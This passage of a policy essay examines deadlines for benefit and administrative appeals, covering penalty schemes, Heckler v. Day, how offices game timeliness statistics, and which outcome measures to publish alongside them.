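In asylum cases, the immigration service was so far behind that the penalties became a large expense without producing decisions. The legislature suspended them for asylum applications in 2020. In November 2022 the country's highest administrative court ruled that the state could abolish the automatic penalty in these cases, but not the penalty that judges impose, because EU law entitles applicants to an effective remedy.

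The agency that compensates families whom the tax authority had wrongly pursued over childcare benefit also made many late decisions. Parents who went to court could get an earlier decision date than those who did not, although the agency had no more staff than before. A penalty can prompt a manager to deal with a neglected file, but when the whole office is short of reviewers, it mostly moves people with lawyers up the queue.

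These episodes come from services in crisis, so they do not show whether the penalty makes an ordinary, adequately staffed office faster. It may well, because a manager there can avoid the penalty by deciding on time.

### Court orders and Heckler v. Day

In the United States, a group of disability claimants in Vermont persuaded a federal trial court that they were waiting unreasonably long. The judge set 90-day limits for reconsiderations and hearings across the state, including for future claimants, and ordered the government to pay interim benefits whenever it was late. The order came close to turning a vague duty into an individual deadline with an automatic consequence.

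In *Heckler v. Day* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out the order by five votes to four. The government did not dispute that the law required hearings within a reasonable time, or that the delays in the named claimants' cases had broken it. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that Congress knew about the delays and had repeatedly considered mandatory deadlines, but had declined to impose them, partly for fear that decisions would become less accurate and less consistent. For judges to set deadlines anyway, he wrote, would be an "unwarranted judicial intrusion".

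Justice Thurgood Marshall argued in dissent that the majority had confused Congress's refusal to set one deadline for the entire country with an instruction to courts to leave people without a remedy where a judge had found actual violations. He saw the Vermont order as a remedy for such violations.

Marshall's reading of the legislative history is persuasive, since a legislature can reject a uniform rule without approving every delay that follows. But the majority had the better practical point, because a national agency can meet a deadline in Vermont by taking staff from states where nobody has sued, and a judge who hears only the Vermont case will not see the delays this causes for claimants in those states.

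The decision left judges free to order relief for individuals whose cases had taken unreasonably long. That helps a claimant with a lawyer, but it works poorly when a faulty model stops hundreds of payments at once, because each person would have to prove her own delay. It is also too slow for a five-day limit, which would usually expire long before a court could hear the case.

The majority's reasoning is much weaker where the law already sets a specific time limit, because a judge who enforces it is carrying out the legislature's choice. Even then, the claimant needs a law that allows her to sue. A legislature that wants people to be able to rely on a deadline of five business days should therefore specify both the deadline and the consequence of missing it.

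### Meeting the target without a better review

Stronger consequences for missing deadlines give an office more reason to improve its figures without improving its service. The simplest way is to reject appeals as incomplete. Suppose an office receives 100 appeals and can decide 80 of them on time. If it rejects 15 of the other 20 for a missing form and leaves them out of its statistics, it can report 80 out of 85, or 94%, instead of 80%. When those 15 people appeal again, they get a new filing date, so the office may meet the deadline for them too, and its figures omit the time they waited before the rejection.

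Public bodies have made waits look shorter before by recording a later start date. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs examined the waits of 226 patients in the Phoenix health system. According to official data, they waited an average of 24 days for a first primary care appointment, but the inspectors found the average was 115. Staff had also left about 1,700 waiting veterans off the official list. An appeals office that records its own filing dates could understate its delays in the same way.

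Taking easy cases first can be sensible, since it gets many people a quick answer, but it becomes a problem when the office never reaches the hard ones. The US unemployment percentages count only appeals that the state has decided, so a manager whose office is close to the passing mark does better by leaving old appeals undecided. Suppose a state issues 1,000 decisions in a month, 800 of them within 45 days, and passes with 80%. If it also decides 200 appeals that are a year old, only 800 of its 1,200 decisions are on time, and it fails with 67%.

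The federal limit on the average age of open appeals counters this, since those files raise the average every day they stay open. Both measures are needed, because a state could lower the average age by dismissing its oldest appeals, but its percentages would then look worse.

In April 2026, Washington issued more than half of its decisions between day 31 and day 45, and only 10% in the next 15 days. Reviewers may have been working to the 45-day mark, but hearing notices and calendars also push cases towards similar dates. A state trying to game the standard would presumably have done better on its 30-day part.

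A missed deadline can also uphold the original decision by default. If the UK tax authority fails to finish an internal review in time, the law treats the review as having upheld the authority's view. The taxpayer can then go to a tribunal, so she does not have to keep waiting. The same rule would be dangerous in a benefits office, because a refusal would stand whenever the reviewer was late, and many claimants would take it as final.

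Silent defaults are harder to detect when a reviewer signs a refusal on the fifth day. Figures on US disability benefits, for example, can hide the reasons for an apparent improvement. The Social Security Administration announced that its backlog of claims had fallen by 30% and that the wait at the hearing level was 265 days, the lowest in two decades, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*. *In the Last Year, It’s Gotten a Lot Worse*, a study of barriers to those benefits, cites an Urban Institute report that linked the smaller backlog to fewer new claims and more denials. The denials may have been correct, and they concerned first claims, not appeals. Still, the size of a backlog doesn't show whether it shrank because fewer people applied or because officials refused more claims.

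### Figures to publish beside timeliness

An office that publishes only how often it meets its deadlines encourages all of this. In the hypothetical comparison below, two offices each receive 1,000 appeals against similar decisions.

| Measure | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed within five business days | 92% | 98% |
| Rejected as incomplete | 20 | 180 |
| Withdrawn | 30 | 120 |
| Decided on the merits | 950 | 700 |
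| Reversal rate | 30% | 15% |
| Decisions reversed at the next level | 5 of 50 | 27 of 60 |
| Median business days from appeal to restored payment | 7 | 16 |

Office B does better on the only figure that most offices publish, but it changed the decision for 105 people, compared with 285 at Office A.

The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates* counts a case as reversed when the party who appealed wins, whether that is the claimant or the employer. In March 2026, appellants won 509 of Oregon's 1,647 first-level decisions, according to the State of Oregon's *5130* (2026). Claimants won 444 of their 1,469 appeals, about 30%, and employers won 65 of 178, about 37%. Many of those employer wins presumably took a benefit away from a claimant, so the combined rate does not show how often people who lost money win their appeals.

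A breakdown by type of dispute is even more useful. The California Unemployment Insurance Appeals Board's *Lower Authority Effect on Appellant Interest* (2026) lists outcomes under each section of the state's unemployment code. An office that uses models could report them for each model and version. If appellants win 15% of cases overall but 60% of those that began with a particular payroll match, the office should investigate that match.

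A low reversal rate may mean that first decisions are good or that reviews are careless, and reversals at the next level help to show which. In Oregon, 28 of 81 second-level decisions (about 35%) favored the appellant. That does not mean a third of first-level decisions were wrong, because people choose which cases to take further. A sudden rise in the second-level reversal rate after an office introduces a short deadline would be a better warning of careless reviews than the rate itself.

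These two rates leave out everyone who never appeals. The National Employment Law Project's *Workers Denied* (2025) reports that between 9% and 19% of unemployment denials over the past ten years were improper. In Wisconsin, claimants appealed about 10% of denials before the pandemic and 20% during it, according to TMJ4's *Audit Wisconsin below federal unemployment appeal regulations*. An office can estimate the errors in unappealed decisions only by checking a random sample of them.

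Quality scores can help identify states that are fast but careless, if the standard is demanding enough. While 19 states exceeded the limit on the age of first-level appeals, only one fell short of the federal quality standard, and the national average score was 96.6%. Perhaps most slow states are careful, but a standard that almost every state meets is not much use for finding careless ones.

The office should report withdrawals as a separate outcome because people withdraw for very different reasons. Some withdraw after the office has corrected the mistake informally, which is a good result. Others find work, become discouraged or misunderstand a letter telling them that their appeal is incomplete. The office should record why each person withdrew and whether it had already restored the payment, and phone a sample of them to check.

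The time until money is restored is the hardest figure to find. Federal statistics on unemployment appeals measure the time from filing to decision, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Time Lapse & Average Age of Appeals*, so a state could take another month to pay without changing its results. An office already has the appeal date in its appeals register and the payment date in its payment system. It should count from the first appeal, even if it rejected that appeal as incomplete, and publish figures for the slowest tenth of cases as well as the median. For the woman in the payroll case, the count ends on Thursday 18 June, when the arrears reached her account.
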